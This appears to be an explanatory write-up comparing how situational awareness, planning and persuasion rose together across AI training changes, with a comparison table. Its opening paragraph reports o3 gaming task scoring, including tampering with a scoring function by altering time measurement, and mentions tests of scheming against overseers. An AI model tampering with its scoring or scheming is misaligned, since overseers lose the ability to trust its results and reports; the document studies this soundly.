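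The o3 card describes one model from the start of the agentic period in more detail. METR found that o3 exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends, and caught it gaming the scoring in about 1% of task attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, o3 tampered with the scoring function, for example by changing how the program measured time. This tampering fits with the growth of metagaming during o3's reinforcement learning. But Apollo found that o3 scored lower than o1 on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. Those tests measure willingness as well as ability, so the lower score doesn't mean that o3 had less situational awareness.

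### Which capabilities rose together

The table lists the closest before-and-after comparisons. A dash means none of the work described here includes that measurement, though it may exist elsewhere.

| Change | Same base model? | Situational awareness | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and preference tuning | Yes | Chat models beat their base models on the Situational Awareness Dataset | GPT-4 on METR's tasks: 5% → 20% | — |
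| Reasoning training, GPT-4o to o1-preview | Probably | Self-knowledge: moderate → strong | Blocksworld: 35.5% → 97.8% | ChangeMyView: 80th–90th percentile for both |
| Part of o3's reinforcement learning | Yes | Mentions of alignment tests: 2% → 20.6% | — | — |
| Agentic training of GLM 4.6 on Corecraft | Yes | — | Tool Decathlon: 18.8% → 25.6% | — |
| Newer chat post-training of GPT-4o | Probably | — | — | 3.5 points more opinion change |
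| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Yes, but V3 learned from an R1 predecessor | — | — | — |

Only o1-preview has measurements of all three capabilities: planning, situational awareness and persuasion. Planning and situational awareness rose together in that release. Both probably also rose with instruction tuning, although the evidence for that comes from different models. Persuasion did not clearly rise with either of them. Its main measured gains came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and from later chat training.

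A jump in planning alone could have narrowed the gap between planning and persuasion. GPT-4o was already more persuasive than most Reddit users on OpenAI's tests when it failed about two thirds of short planning puzzles. By those standards, persuasion was more advanced, so reasoning training let planning catch up. With a stricter standard for persuasion, such as beating professional persuaders, the same jump could have put planning ahead of persuasion and widened the gap.

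OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed between GPT-4o and o1. For example, it may have added data about AI systems during the same training, and then the gains in self-knowledge and planning would have separate causes. The fact that both gains arrived in the same release therefore doesn't establish that one kind of training produced them.

None of the table's comparisons for the agentic period measures more than one capability. The trials with human participants that included newer models did not test those models before agentic training.
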